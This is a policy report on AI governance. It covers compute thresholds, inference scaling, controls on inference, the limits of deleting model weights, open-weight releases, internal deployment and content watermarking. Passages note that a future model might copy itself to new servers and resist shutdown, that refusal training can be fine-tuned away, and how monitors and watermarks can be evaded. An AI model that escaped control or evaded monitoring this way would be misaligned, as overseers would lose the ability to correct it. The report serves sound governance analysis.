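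| Fall per year | Basis | Tenfold fall | 100-fold fall | 500-fold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 5.7 years |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 3.5 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI author's guess | 1 year | 2 years | 2.7 years |
| 16× | MIRI, median | 0.8 years | 1.7 years | 2.2 years |
| 60× | MIRI, weighted average | 0.6 years | 1.1 years | 1.5 years |

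A 100-fold fall in compute needs would bring a model that takes 10^26 operations today down to MIRI's proposed cap of 10^24. A 500-fold fall would let somebody train it in a year on 16 H100s, the most that MIRI's treaty would allow outside a monitored site. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the 500-fold fall would take less than six years if the rate holds.

### Why the estimates differ

Part of the gap comes from what each study counts. The threefold estimate covers only pre-training, and its data predate the first reasoning models. Scher's figures also include post-training, where a single improvement often has the same effect as multiplying training compute by 5 to 30.

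Scher also measures catch-up, which is how quickly developers can match a level of ability that someone else has already reached. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can use distillation, which means training a student model on a better model's answers. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the teacher's training compute. Estimates of algorithmic progress usually count only the student's compute, so a successful distillation looks like a large gain in efficiency.

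Catch-up is the right thing to measure for a compute limit, because the regulator wants to know when a capability becomes available below the limit. But Scher's data come from a period when frontier developers kept training better teacher models. A worldwide cap would stop them from doing so, so catch-up would probably be slower under a cap than in the data.

Some efficiency gains may also depend on scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the older LSTM. The transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Extrapolated to 10^23, the advantage exceeds 20,000 times, and most of it comes from two innovations. If this pattern holds, a cap would also keep developers from getting the efficiency gains that appear only in larger runs. The evidence is thin, though, because the extrapolation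 reaches 100,000 times beyond the largest experiments, which stopped at 10^18 operations.

The data are also poor. Most leading developers do not publish their training compute, and benchmarks become too easy within a few years, so few AI models can be compared over long periods. Newer models may also score well because their developers trained them for the tests, which would exaggerate progress. One of the statistical models assumes that all developers have equally good methods at any given time. According to the economist Parker Whitfill, dropping that assumption could reduce the estimated growth rate by as much as a factor of nine. The compute needed for a given capability almost certainly falls several-fold a year, but legislators should not write any of these estimates into a formula.

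### Spending the compute after training

A developer can also improve a trained model's results by running it for longer, which is called inference scaling. A reasoning model such as OpenAI's o1, released in late 2024, writes out intermediate steps, and can correct them, before it answers. Other methods run a model many times and keep the best answer. On some science and mathematics tests, early reasoning models did as well as conventional models trained with ten times the compute. Limits on training compute don't capture this gain because the extra compute is used after training.

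Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance*, gives two reasons why using more compute at inference could undermine training thresholds. One is that a model trained with 10^24 operations might perform like one trained with 10^27 if its owner ran it with 10,000 times more inference compute. That would be far too expensive for every query, but the owner could save the extra compute for a few important tasks. OpenAI's o3 has already used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model.

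Ord also argues that developers could use inference to train better models, in a loop called iterated distillation and amplification. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go this way. Its network at first suggested moves at random, and the system found stronger ones by searching through thousands of possible continuations. DeepMind trained the network to predict those stronger moves without searching, then used the improved network to guide the next round of search. After 40 days and 29 million games against itself, the system had a rating of 5,185, while the best human players were in the low 3,000s. The final network played at a professional level even without search.

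If the loop worked for language models, a developer could keep improving a model without making it larger. Ord cautions that it may not work. A game of Go has a clear winner, which most real tasks lack, and no developer was known to have succeeded with a language model when Ord wrote. A compute limit would cover the loop only if it counted the compute used to produce the training data, as Aguirre's rule would.

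*Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, August 2026), a paper from a MIRI fellowship, tests both arguments on public benchmark results. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, models trained with about 10^25 operations needed 111,300 tokens to score 70%, while models trained with about 10^24 needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla concludes that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference compute (1.4 orders of magnitude) to perform as well.

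That estimate of the tradeoff is uncertain because it comes from one benchmark. The two token counts differ by a factor of only 14, which is closer to 1.2 orders of magnitude. Models trained with less compute also tend to be smaller and use less compute per token, so the actual increase in inference compute may be smaller still.

Both figures are close to Ord's example, in which 10,000 times more inference makes up for 1,000 times less training. The sources differ on how far a developer can push this trade. In Ruiloba Portilla's data, extra tokens bring diminishing gains in every half-year period, and scores eventually level off. Models with more training compute also score higher at any given number of tokens. A small model therefore can't match a much larger one just by running longer, so a training limit still restricts what the small model's owner can do with it.

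However, newer models score higher for the same number of tokens, and on most of the benchmarks they can use more tokens before their scores level off. Some of the levelling off may be due to the tests themselves, since no model can score above 100%. The analysis also leaves out repeated sampling, where a developer generates many answers and filters them.

Extra inference also substitutes for training compute better on some tasks than on others. Ruiloba Portilla compared gpt-oss-20b with gpt-oss-120b, which took nine times as much compute to train. The larger model gained about five times as much from each extra token on SciCode, a test of scientific programming, but the smaller model gained more on tau2-bench. Larger models generally had the advantage on harder tests. If the dangerous tasks that most worry regulators are also hard, inference may be a poor substitute for training in those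 cases, although two models are not much evidence.

Ruiloba Portilla has only circumstantial evidence that developers are using data generated by their models to train better ones. Relative to the size that would make the best use of their training compute, models shrink by about 40% a year, which makes them cheaper to run. The cost of running a standard set of tests at a given level of ability falls about 73-fold a year. Both trends would make it cheaper to generate training data, but a company that only wanted to serve its customers cheaply would make the same choices, so the data can't show whether any developer is improving its models this way.

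DeepSeek-R1 is evidence that the compute needed for training is falling. The model matched the reported performance of o1, though DeepSeek trained it with compute well below the European threshold. Caparelli Piochi's *The Inference Gap* presents it as a real case of inference defeating a threshold, but o1 is also a reasoning model that uses extra inference, so the case is weaker evidence for that claim.

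### Whether compute ever tracked danger

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that compute was a bad guide to risk from the start. On that view, better methods do little to weaken the limit's protection, because it never gave much. Hooker points out that the policies set limits of 10^25 or 10^26 operations without justifying those numbers, and that researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale. Small models also often beat large ones. For example, Aya 23 8B easily outperforms BLOOM 176B, despite having only 4.5% as many parameters.

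This last comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. It compares parameters rather than compute, and a model with a tenth of the parameters takes just as much compute to train on ten times the data. BLOOM is also about two years older, and algorithmic progress should let small new models beat large old ones. Such results are better evidence that a fixed limit goes out of date than that compute made no difference.

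Hooker's case is stronger on the link between capability and risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), a policy paper from the AI company where Hooker led a research lab, notes that risk also depends on the training data, the safety work and how people use the model. Cohere contrasts compute with birth weight, which doctors use as a threshold because its link to harm is direct and well established. The comparison is fair, though Cohere sells AI models and so has an interest in how governments regulate them.

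*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) accepts much of this and calls compute "a very crude proxy for risk", but still defends the thresholds. Training compute correlates with a model's prediction error, prediction error with its capabilities, and capabilities with risk, though none of these correlations is perfect. If each were 0.8, and compute and risk were related only through this chain, they would correlate at only about 0.5.

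They propose using a threshold only as a first filter. It picks out the models that need a closer look, and tests of those models then determine which safeguards the developer needs. American environmental regulators similarly check whether a contaminant's concentration passes a set level before they start a full risk assessment. Capability would be a better measure than compute, but developers can estimate a model's compute before the model exists, when they can't yet test its capability.

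Much of the disagreement is about which risks matter. Hooker gives weight to harms from today's models, such as toxic text and leaks of personal data, which grow with model size even in models trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. Heim and Koessler are concerned with large-scale harm from the most capable models, and would deal with problems like privacy through rules for models of every size. For their purpose, it matters most that the largest training runs still produce the most capable models. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* made this point when GPT-4 was the leading model, and Ruiloba Portilla's results suggest that more training compute still helps.

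The filter defence therefore works reasonably well for a threshold, where the developer of a harmless model caught by mistake only has to do some paperwork and testing. It does not work for a cap, which prohibits a model above the limit without further review. Falling compute needs also make a worse mistake more likely, because a dangerous model that uses too little compute to trigger the filter may never be examined closely. Heim and Koessler expected the link between compute and risk to weaken gradually, but if compute needs fell tenfold each year, it would weaken faster than most legislatures could respond.

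Their advice to count only pre-training compute is already dated. They gave it because later training usually added about 1% to the total, but Ord cites reports that xAI used roughly as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training when it developed Grok 4.

### Moving the limit

If a fixed limit weakens, a government can change it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom requested, recommends that policymakers be able to update a threshold's value and replace compute with another measure. Algorithmic progress is a reason to lower a threshold, but growth in the number of models above it is a reason to raise it. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028 and 81 will exceed 10^26, which could overwhelm a small regulator. Heim and Koessler would also raise a threshold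 if experience showed that models just above it were safe, or if society had learned to defend itself against them.

Hooker proposes a threshold that adjusts to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, ranked on several measures besides compute. This would keep the regulator's workload more manageable, but it would exempt a model once enough other models outranked it, even though its capabilities had not changed. That makes sense for capabilities that society has adapted to, but not for something like help with building a biological weapon, which does not become safer because newer models are better at it.

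When a limit is high, a government can lower it and still affect only well-funded developers. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips for a run of 10^26 operations, an American-style threshold, would cost about $70 million. A run of 10^25 operations would still cost about $7 million.

A low cap has much less room to fall. If the compute needed for the same capabilities fell tenfold a year, MIRI's cap would have to drop from 10^24 operations to 10^23 after one year and 10^22 after two, the level at which its treaty now starts to monitor training runs. The limit on unmonitored hardware would also have to shrink, from 16 H100s to one or two within about a year. Even at threefold a year, it would reach a single chip in two and a half years. Inspectors would then have to track individual chips in universities and small companies. Barnett accepts that smaller limits make tracking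 harder and more intrusive, and thinks compute-based governance would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip were enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

A government could change the test instead of the number. Ord suggests a second, lower threshold of perhaps 10^24 operations for models further trained to use large amounts of inference compute. A government could also regulate models by what they can do with plenty of inference compute. Developers who follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models already have to take inference into account. Either approach would catch models that a single threshold misses, but both are more complicated.

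A fixed limit may also speed up the fall in compute needs that weakens it. Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* argues that a threshold gives developers one more reason to find methods that use less compute. The effect is probably small, since compute is expensive and developers already have a strong reason to save it.

### What a government cannot undo

Barnett, a MIRI researcher who mentored Ruiloba Portilla's project, asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they decided to do so later. *The Closing Window* lists 15 developments that would make this harder and grades how easily each could be reversed:

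| Reversibility | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Continued algorithmic progress; new paradigms and inference scaling; development of catastrophically dangerous models; release of such models; release of autonomous models |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chip production; training spread over many sites; failure of research restrictions; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical changes |
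| Reversible | Subversion of hardware monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of international verification; lack of deterrence and enforcement |

Most of the reversible items are political. A state that refuses inspectors in 2026 can admit them in 2030, perhaps after an accident. But by then researchers will have spent four more years improving their methods, and that progress can't be reversed. If the compute needed for a given capability fell tenfold each year, the inspectors would be looking for training runs 10,000 times smaller than in 2026.

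The developments also make one another worse. Better training methods force governments to monitor smaller clusters. This makes verification more intrusive and gives states another reason to refuse it. Training spread over many sites would have a similar effect if developers could combine clusters that each fall under the legal limit. Barnett therefore wants governments to track chips, keep chipmaking concentrated and develop monitoring technology now, while these steps are still fairly cheap.

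The grades are one researcher's judgements, and the paper gives no method for assigning them. They are also coarse, since the table rates the loss of existing chips as difficult to reverse, while the text suggests that widespread proliferation might be effectively irreversible. A sceptic could use the same table to argue against compute limits. If nobody can reverse algorithmic progress and governments do not restrict research, tracking chips only delays the point at which limits stop working. Barnett's answer is to restrict some research as well, but such restrictions are much harder to enforce than a limit on chips. Still, a few years' delay could be very valuable if governments used it to prepare.

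### Training an equally able model with a tenth of the compute

The second test decision, to train an equally able model with a tenth of the compute, shows the weakness of compute as a proxy. Suppose one developer uses 2 × 10^26 operations and another gets the same result with 2 × 10^25. California's threshold covers the first model but not the second. The European threshold covers both, MIRI's cap would forbid both, and Aguirre's would allow both once the developers had registered them. With slightly better methods, the second developer could fall below the European threshold too, although the Commission could still choose to cover the model.

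None of these rules makes it an offence to choose the more efficient method. A compute limit depends only on the size of the training run, so a developer who uses that method can face fewer duties for a model that is just as dangerous. To treat that model the same as one trained with more compute, a regulator would have to test what both can do. If the compute needed falls tenfold a year, even an ordinary developer could train the same model below the American threshold a year later.

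## Control over models that already exist

Limits on training don't affect finished models, so a government that wants to control those models has to control their use. That is harder, because a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but, as Barnett notes, only a few to run. The weights of the top open models take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. The 16 H100s that MIRI's treaty would leave unmonitored have about 1.3 terabytes of memory in total, so they could probably hold and run such a model.

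Commercial services are still easy to find because they run many copies in large data centres, but a single copy running in a rented office would be harder to find. MIRI's treaty would not restrict the use of today's models. Barnett expects that if somebody trained a catastrophically dangerous model, governments would have to monitor even small clusters. Inspectors would either look for forbidden work, such as designing biological weapons, or check that the chips ran only approved models. Barnett concludes that never training the model would be far easier.

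### Why nobody can prove deletion

A government could order a developer to delete a dangerous model, but the developer couldn't prove that it had obeyed. Training puts copies of the weights on many chips, and engineers save more copies along the way. Even a tamper-proof log of those copies might not be enough, because attackers can sometimes recover weights from physical signals that a chip gives off, such as its power use. The developer could do this much more easily than an outsider because it has the hardware in its own building. Nuclear inspectors can account for uranium because, unlike a file, it can't be in two places at once. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

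*ZK-APEX* (2025) describes a cryptographic method for proving "unlearning", which means removing the influence of particular data from a trained model. The owner commits to the old model with a cryptographic fingerprint, then alters the model and proves that the alteration followed the agreed procedure, without revealing the weights. A system that requires such proofs can reject any model except the altered one. However, the proof can't show that the owner deleted every copy of the old weights, because it covers only the computation that altered them.

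### Twenty controls on inference

If a model can't be reliably deleted, governments have to rely on controlling inference. Ansari's *Beyond Training* (2026), a companion to his review of hardware controls, classifies 20 ways to do this. Monitoring controls record what a model is doing, verification controls show that the records are true, and enforcement controls restrict what the model can do. Ansari used documentation from four providers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock) to rate how ready each control is. He found that 15 of the 20 rely on technology that at least one major provider already uses.

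| Family | Commercial basis today | Not yet |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Token counts for each request; separate counts for hidden reasoning; records of the region that served a request; customer identity and request tracing | Classifying the type of work; energy use for each request |
| Verification | Signed records of the tools a model used; reports of capability tests; logs of sources retrieved; visible reasoning | Attested hardware; cryptographic proofs of inference; a certificate for each output |
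| Enforcement | Access control; output filters; geographic limits; rate limits; rules on what an AI agent may do; isolated environments for its tools; suspension and off-switches | None |

Request tracing is a typical monitoring control. The provider registers a customer, in some cases after checking identity documents, and issues a secret key. The customer's software sends the key with every request, so the provider can link an account to the question, the answer and the computing used. The provider keeps a log, so an investigator can later ask who sent a particular request. OpenAI keeps its logs for 30 days by default, but approved customers can opt out of having their content stored.

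A regulator who relies on those logs has to trust the provider. Attested hardware, a verification control, would reduce that need. The provider runs the model in a sealed environment that the rest of the machine can't read or alter. When the model loads, the hardware computes a fingerprint of the software and weights, then signs it with a key built into the chip. An outside verifier checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the approved model's. If the provider has substituted another model, the fingerprints will differ. Nvidia's H100 already supports this kind of sealed computing, but none of the four providers offers it for requests to its models. Ansari thinks they could offer it within two or three years and that the obstacle is commercial rather than technical.

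Output filters are the most familiar enforcement control. The model drafts an answer, and a second program, often a smaller model trained to recognise prohibited material, scores the draft. If the score exceeds a threshold, the provider blocks or changes the answer. It may also suspend customers who keep trying to get prohibited material. Providers implement filters differently. Anthropic filters on its own servers, while OpenAI offers a free filter that the customer's software has to call. A law that required only "output filtering" would therefore mean different things at different companies.

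### Who the controls can stop

Companies built most of this technology for billing and preventing abuse, and its existence does not show how well it would withstand a determined opponent. Ansari rated that separately for four kinds of opponent (the model's developer, the operator who runs it, a user, and somebody who retrains it), each at three levels of resources. Thirteen of the 20 controls are adequate against a user with few resources, but only three against one with the resources of a state.

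Ansari rates 17 of the 20 controls inadequate against a state that operates the model itself, and gives the other three partial credit. A state with its own data centre doesn't need an account with a provider, and it can switch off the filters and falsify the logs. Two of the three partial controls, attested hardware and signed tool records, depend on cryptographic keys that even a state would have to steal or subvert. Ansari credits the third, rate limits, because an operator still has to go through commercial platforms to reach commercial scale. That seems generous, since a state with enough chips would not need those platforms.

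To check the readiness ratings, an engineer from outside the field rated seven of the 20 controls, picked at random, without seeing Ansari's answers. The two agreed on five controls and differed by one step on the others. Cohen's kappa is 0.74 when a one-step difference counts as partial agreement, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It falls to 0.53 when a one-step difference counts as disagreement, and with only seven controls, a single changed rating would move it by about 0.13.

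The engineer was stricter in both disagreements, over signed tool records and visible reasoning. If the engineer is right, 13 controls have a commercial basis instead of 15. The check makes it less likely that the ratings reflect one person's quirks, but it is too small to establish much more. It also covered only readiness, so Ansari alone rated the controls against different opponents. The conclusion about states is still fairly safe, because it follows from who owns the machines.

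### Serving customers from the cloud

Controls on inference work best when a company keeps the weights on its own servers and sells access. The provider can observe a request, trace it to an account, produce the log as proof and cut off the customer. It can also limit how often a customer sends requests. Anthropic allows 50 requests a minute in its lowest tier and 4,000 in its highest numbered tier. A regulator could require lower limits for a risky model without requiring any new equipment.

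Cloud platforms that host other companies' models add their own controls to the developer's. On Vertex AI, Google filters the images that customers send to Anthropic's models for suspected child abuse. It also keeps logs of requests to certain advanced models for 60 days, regardless of the developer's policy. Ansari judges that ten of the 20 controls would be primary tools for such platforms, compared with seven for a national regulator and one for a self-regulating industry.

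Inference is also the only stage that many governments can control, because no frontier training happens in their countries. Even then, their authority may be incomplete, because a user in one country can send a request to a company based in a second, which runs the model in a third on chips from a fourth.

### The privacy of queries

Someone who monitors queries may learn about a user's illness, debts or politics, whereas an inspector who examines a training run learns about a company's computation. Monitoring queries would also affect far more people, because millions use frontier models and only tens of organisations train them. Ansari accepts this privacy objection and says that monitoring queries is legally closer to communications surveillance than to financial reporting. It is unclear whether existing privacy laws would allow monitoring detailed enough to be effective.

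A regulator can use token counts, account identities and rate limits to find out who is using a lot of computing, without reading anyone's messages. These methods are less good at finding harmful use, because a dangerous question can be short and a careful user can spread requests over many accounts.

Providers could instead hold the data themselves and report only suspicious cases. Under anti-money-laundering rules, banks in more than 200 jurisdictions identify their customers and report suspicious activity, so governments don't have to read every transaction. Because AI providers already keep logs, this would add less intrusion than a new state database, but it would still produce many false alarms. If a filter wrongly flagged one in 10,000 harmless requests, a billion such requests would produce 100,000 false alarms, each of which could expose a private conversation to a human reviewer.

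Technology may eventually ease the conflict. Attested hardware could check a request inside the sealed environment and release only the result, though no legal framework yet requires this in a form that protects privacy. Cryptographic proofs could do something similar, but they require far too much computation for frontier models. For now, the bank model seems the most defensible, especially if governments apply it only to the most capable models. Heavier surveillance would also give people with something to hide a reason to run a downloaded model themselves.

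### Publishing the weights

A person who downloads a model's weights can query it without limit and examine its internal workings, while a customer of a cloud service gets a limited number of answers and may not know the model's design. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (2026) draws this contrast when discussing whether attackers could identify people from an AI model trained on their data. Because nobody can withdraw released weights, any assessment of this risk has to rest on evidence gathered before release and allow for attacks that may be developed later. The same is true of other dangers, since better tools or more compute at inference could make a published model more dangerous than it was when its developer tested it.

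Most safeguards do not apply to copies of a model's weights outside the company. Account checks, rate limits and external filters run on the provider's servers, so a downloaded copy does not include them. A developer can train the model to refuse harmful requests, but anyone who has the weights can undo that training with further fine-tuning.

A government could forbid publishing a model's weights in advance, and it could easily detect a breach by a known company, but punishing the company would not recover the copies. If the developer had shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but could hardly confirm that nobody had made another copy. A future model might also copy itself to new servers and resist attempts to shut it down. Barnett cites a RAND report that considers extreme responses to such a model, including electromagnetic pulses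 and shutting down the internet, and warns that even these might fail.

The value of controlling closed models therefore depends partly on how soon a comparable open one appears. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January on an index of general capability. Its earlier estimate was three months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a narrower test, reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture assembly.

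The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, on cyberattacks in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* They performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The gap may be wider for the hardest attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3, an open-weights model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. One test measured how far models could get towards exploiting 41 flaws in the software that runs web programs in Chrome. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks.

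These figures suggest that restricting access to a closed model delays wide access to similar abilities by several months, and perhaps longer for the most difficult attacks. That could be enough time to fix software the model can break into, but it is much too short for slower defences, such as building up vaccine production. A government could extend the delay by banning open releases at home, but it would also need the agreement of countries where other developers publish their models.

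### Using a model inside the company

Most of Ansari's controls apply when a provider deals with another party. When a company uses a model only internally, it is the developer, operator and user at once. Of his 60 ratings for cases where the developer is the opponent, 45 are "not applicable". Yet Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, observe that companies increasingly use highly capable models internally to automate AI research, with limited outside oversight.

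*Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025) calls it an open question whether the EU AI Act applies to internal deployment at all, and gives arguments on both sides. Ansari accepts the view that it does, with only narrow exceptions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) finds several ways the Act could apply, but notes that key boundaries are untested. Even for general-purpose models that the Act clearly covers, the EU's code of practice lets the companies that sign it decide the details of implementation.

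California's SB 53 is more explicit, and New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* identifies four duties for large frontier developers:

- The company's safety framework must describe how it assesses catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.
- The company must review its risk assessments before it decides to release a model or "use it extensively internally".
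- Reports of serious incidents must say whether internal use was involved.
- Every quarter, the company must send the state a confidential summary of its assessments of risk from internal use.

These duties give officials information they could not get from satellite images or electricity bills. But the company writes the framework, carries out the assessment and summarises the result. It could also argue that a trial by one research team isn't extensive use. The public sees even less, because the quarterly summaries are confidential.

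Charnock and colleagues find little guidance on what developers should disclose, and propose four categories: the model's capabilities, its internal uses, its safeguards, and how the company governs it. They weigh the benefits of disclosure in each category against the risks, and suggest that developers use the categories for both public documents and private reports to regulators. A common list would make omissions easier to notice. Confirming that the disclosures were true would still require access to the company's systems or staff.

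### Releasing the weights or keeping the model in-house

In the third test decision, a developer with a finished model can release the weights or use the model internally. A law can apply directly to releasing the weights, but it has to work by deterrence because punishment can't undo a release. The threat of a large fine may well deter a company with assets in the country. It will have less effect on a thief or on a foreign developer with no business there.

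Current law regulates internal deployment only by requiring certain procedures. A large developer in California has to review the risks before using a model extensively internally and then report to the state, but the developer still decides whether to use it. A government could instead require permission for internal use. It would then depend on records, inspectors and whistleblowers to discover a breach, since a breach need not be visible outside the company.

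A ban that covers only release could make internal use more common, because a company that has paid to train a model will still want a return on that spending. Outsiders would then know less about the model, and a thief could still copy the weights and publish them.

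## Provenance checks on content, data and models

A model's outputs travel much further than its weights. A government that can't stop people from misusing them may still want to know where a video, a dataset or a new model came from. The evidence comes from a different place in each case:

| Check | What it can establish | Who supplies the evidence | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed metadata on a file | Which device or program signed the file, and whether anyone has changed its protected parts | The camera maker, software company or AI provider | Whether the picture shows a real event |
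| Watermark in text or media | That a particular company's model probably produced some of it | The company that holds the key | Who used the model, and whether the content is true |
| Training-data disclosure | What a developer says it used | The developer | Whether the list is complete and the use lawful |
| Lineage test | Whether one model probably derives from another | Anyone with enough access to both | Whether the derivation was allowed |

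### Signing a file

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google and Microsoft, publishes the main open standard for signed metadata. Its basic unit is the manifest, which *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes as a set of signed statements about a file's origin, its edits and any use of AI. A camera or program computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the file, adds the statements and signs the result with a secret key. Software that later opens the file recomputes the fingerprint and checks the signature against the signer's certificate. If somebody has altered a protected part of the file, the fingerprints no longer match.

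A valid signature shows that the holder of a key signed the file. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) stress in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* that a signature is evidence of a file's history, not of whether the picture is truthful. They also found that the history can be wrong. One photographer used a Nikon Z6 III to sign an AI-generated image. Nikon revoked the camera's certificate in November 2025, but months later one approved checking tool still accepted the signature, another rejected it, and neither mentioned the revocation.

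The researchers also found less dramatic weaknesses. For privacy, the standard lets a camera leave some data outside the protected part of a file. Google's Pixel 10 Pro puts the location there, so the researchers could change it without invalidating the signature. An image from an Arizona government pilot passed the check in January 2025 and failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA is not ready for journalism or legal evidence.

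Most of these are engineering faults that the coalition could fix, for example by making tools check for revoked certificates. It has less control over missing metadata. Screenshots, re-encoding and most upload routes remove the manifest, and nobody has to attach one unless a law requires it. A file without credentials may therefore be fake, or a genuine photograph sent through a messaging app.

### Marking the words themselves

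A watermark is harder to lose because it is part of the content. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) describes a simple text watermark. A secret key divides the model's vocabulary into a green list and a red list, and the model chooses green words somewhat more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice the difference, but a detector with the key can count the green words.

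Without a watermark, the count behaves like the number of heads in a series of coin tosses. It follows a binomial distribution, as *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) sets out. The detector measures how far the actual count, G, lies above the expected one:

z = (G − γN) ÷ √(N × γ × (1 − γ))

N is the number of words and γ is the green share of the vocabulary. (Real systems count tokens, which are often shorter than words.) If half the vocabulary is green, 200 unmarked words should include about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of 7.1. A passage with 130 green words has a z of about 4.2, while one with 110 has a z of about 1.4.

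About one unmarked passage in 75,000 would contain 130 or more green words by chance, but one in 11 would contain 110 or more. A school that checked a million human-written passages would wrongly accuse about 13 authors at the higher cut-off and 90,000 at the lower one. The normal curve, a common shortcut for turning z into a probability, underestimates the false alarm rate at the higher cut-off, giving one in 91,000. *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) reports the same bias in this test, with actual false alarms exceeding the theoretical rate.

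The signal is stronger in longer texts. If 65% of the words are green, as in the first passage, 50 words give a z of only 2.1, while 800 words give 8.5. Editing weakens the signal. If a person rewrote half of the 200 words without favouring either list, the expected green count would fall to 115 and z to 2.1.

Claude models use a more refined method, a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that a model often has several acceptable next words and uses a random number to pick one. The watermark instead computes that number from a secret key and the preceding few words. The choices still look random, but someone with the key can check whether they match the computed numbers. Short passages offer little to check, as do computer code and factual statements, where only one word may be right.

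The mark also doesn't identify the user or show whether Claude wrote the text or heavily edited it. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* adds that a translation or summary of a person's work may carry it. Someone who finds the mark can therefore attribute a text to a company's model, but not to the person who published it. *Toward Accountable AI-Generated Content on Social Platforms* (2026) considers having AI services keep records that link outputs to accounts. These records would help an investigator but reduce privacy somewhat, and they wouldn't help if the person had run an open model at home.

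### Checking a watermark without the key

A regulator may also want to confirm that a company marks its text at all. The company can supply a detector, but then the regulator is relying on the company's own tool. Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, tried to check for marking without the company's detector.

In the test, Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic lists as watermarked, had to write a phrase containing a number and then choose one of four words. Because the watermark depends on the preceding text, the favoured word should change with the number in a consistent way. A published version of the test did not detect this pattern in any of ten initial set-ups.

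Experiments on an open model showed how a test could miss a working watermark. SynthID-Text leaves words unmarked when the text just before them has already appeared. If a company's version also treats text in the user's prompt as having already appeared, a test that supplies the number in the prompt measures only unmarked words. Desyatirikov can't tell whether Claude works this way.

A redesigned test did find an effect. Fable's preference for the favoured word varied by 57 percentage points across the numbers, compared with 7 and 12 points for two Claude models that Anthropic had not yet listed as marked. But Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some numbers than for others, so the result was inconclusive under rules set in advance. An unmarked open model's preference varied just as much. The best evidence came later, when Anthropic began marking the other two Claude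 models and one of them developed the same pattern.

A determined outsider can gather suggestive evidence, but a company accused of not watermarking could easily dispute it. A negative result would be even weaker evidence. For legal proof, a regulator will probably need the key, or supervised access to the system that generates the text.

### How often labels survive

On social media, a mark helps viewers only if the platform reads it and displays a label. In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) tested whether platforms do this. They made 17 realistic images and videos with ten popular AI tools and uploaded them to four platforms in September 2026. Fifteen of the files carried machine-readable signals. After a day, the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads: Instagram 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17, and YouTube, which received only videos, 5 of 8. The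 sample is small and comes from one account, but the missed files were easy cases because nobody had tried to disguise them.

When the researchers downloaded the posts again, the platforms had removed most of the original metadata. Signals detectable by Google's and OpenAI's own checking tools were more likely to survive. This supports using watermarks alongside metadata, though a viewer may have to know which company's tool to try.

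The same study also examined ordinary users' posts. Among 400 posts found with search terms such as "flood", "war" and "trump", its annotators identified 43 deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic media that viewers could mistake for real. Only 14 of these deepfakes had a platform label. Where view counts were available, deepfakes in the wider sample had a median of 160,000 views. The study has not yet been peer reviewed, and its search terms don't give a representative sample of any platform. It still found higher labelling rates than earlier audits did.

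Watermarks do worse against people who want to remove them. In a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a major AI conference, the winning team removed about 95% of the image watermarks with little loss of quality. Text watermarks can survive a fair amount of ordinary rewriting. In a 2023 study, Kirchenbauer and colleagues could still detect their watermark after human paraphrasing, but needed about 800 tokens on average at a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000. We can't tell from either result how today's commercial watermarks would perform, but together they suggest that watermarks work much more reliably against careless users than determined ones.

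### Labelling laws

Three large jurisdictions now require marks on AI-generated content:

| Rule | Main duties | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | AI providers mark synthetic audio, images, video and text; professional users disclose deepfakes | 2 August 2026 for new systems; 2 December 2026 for marking by older ones |
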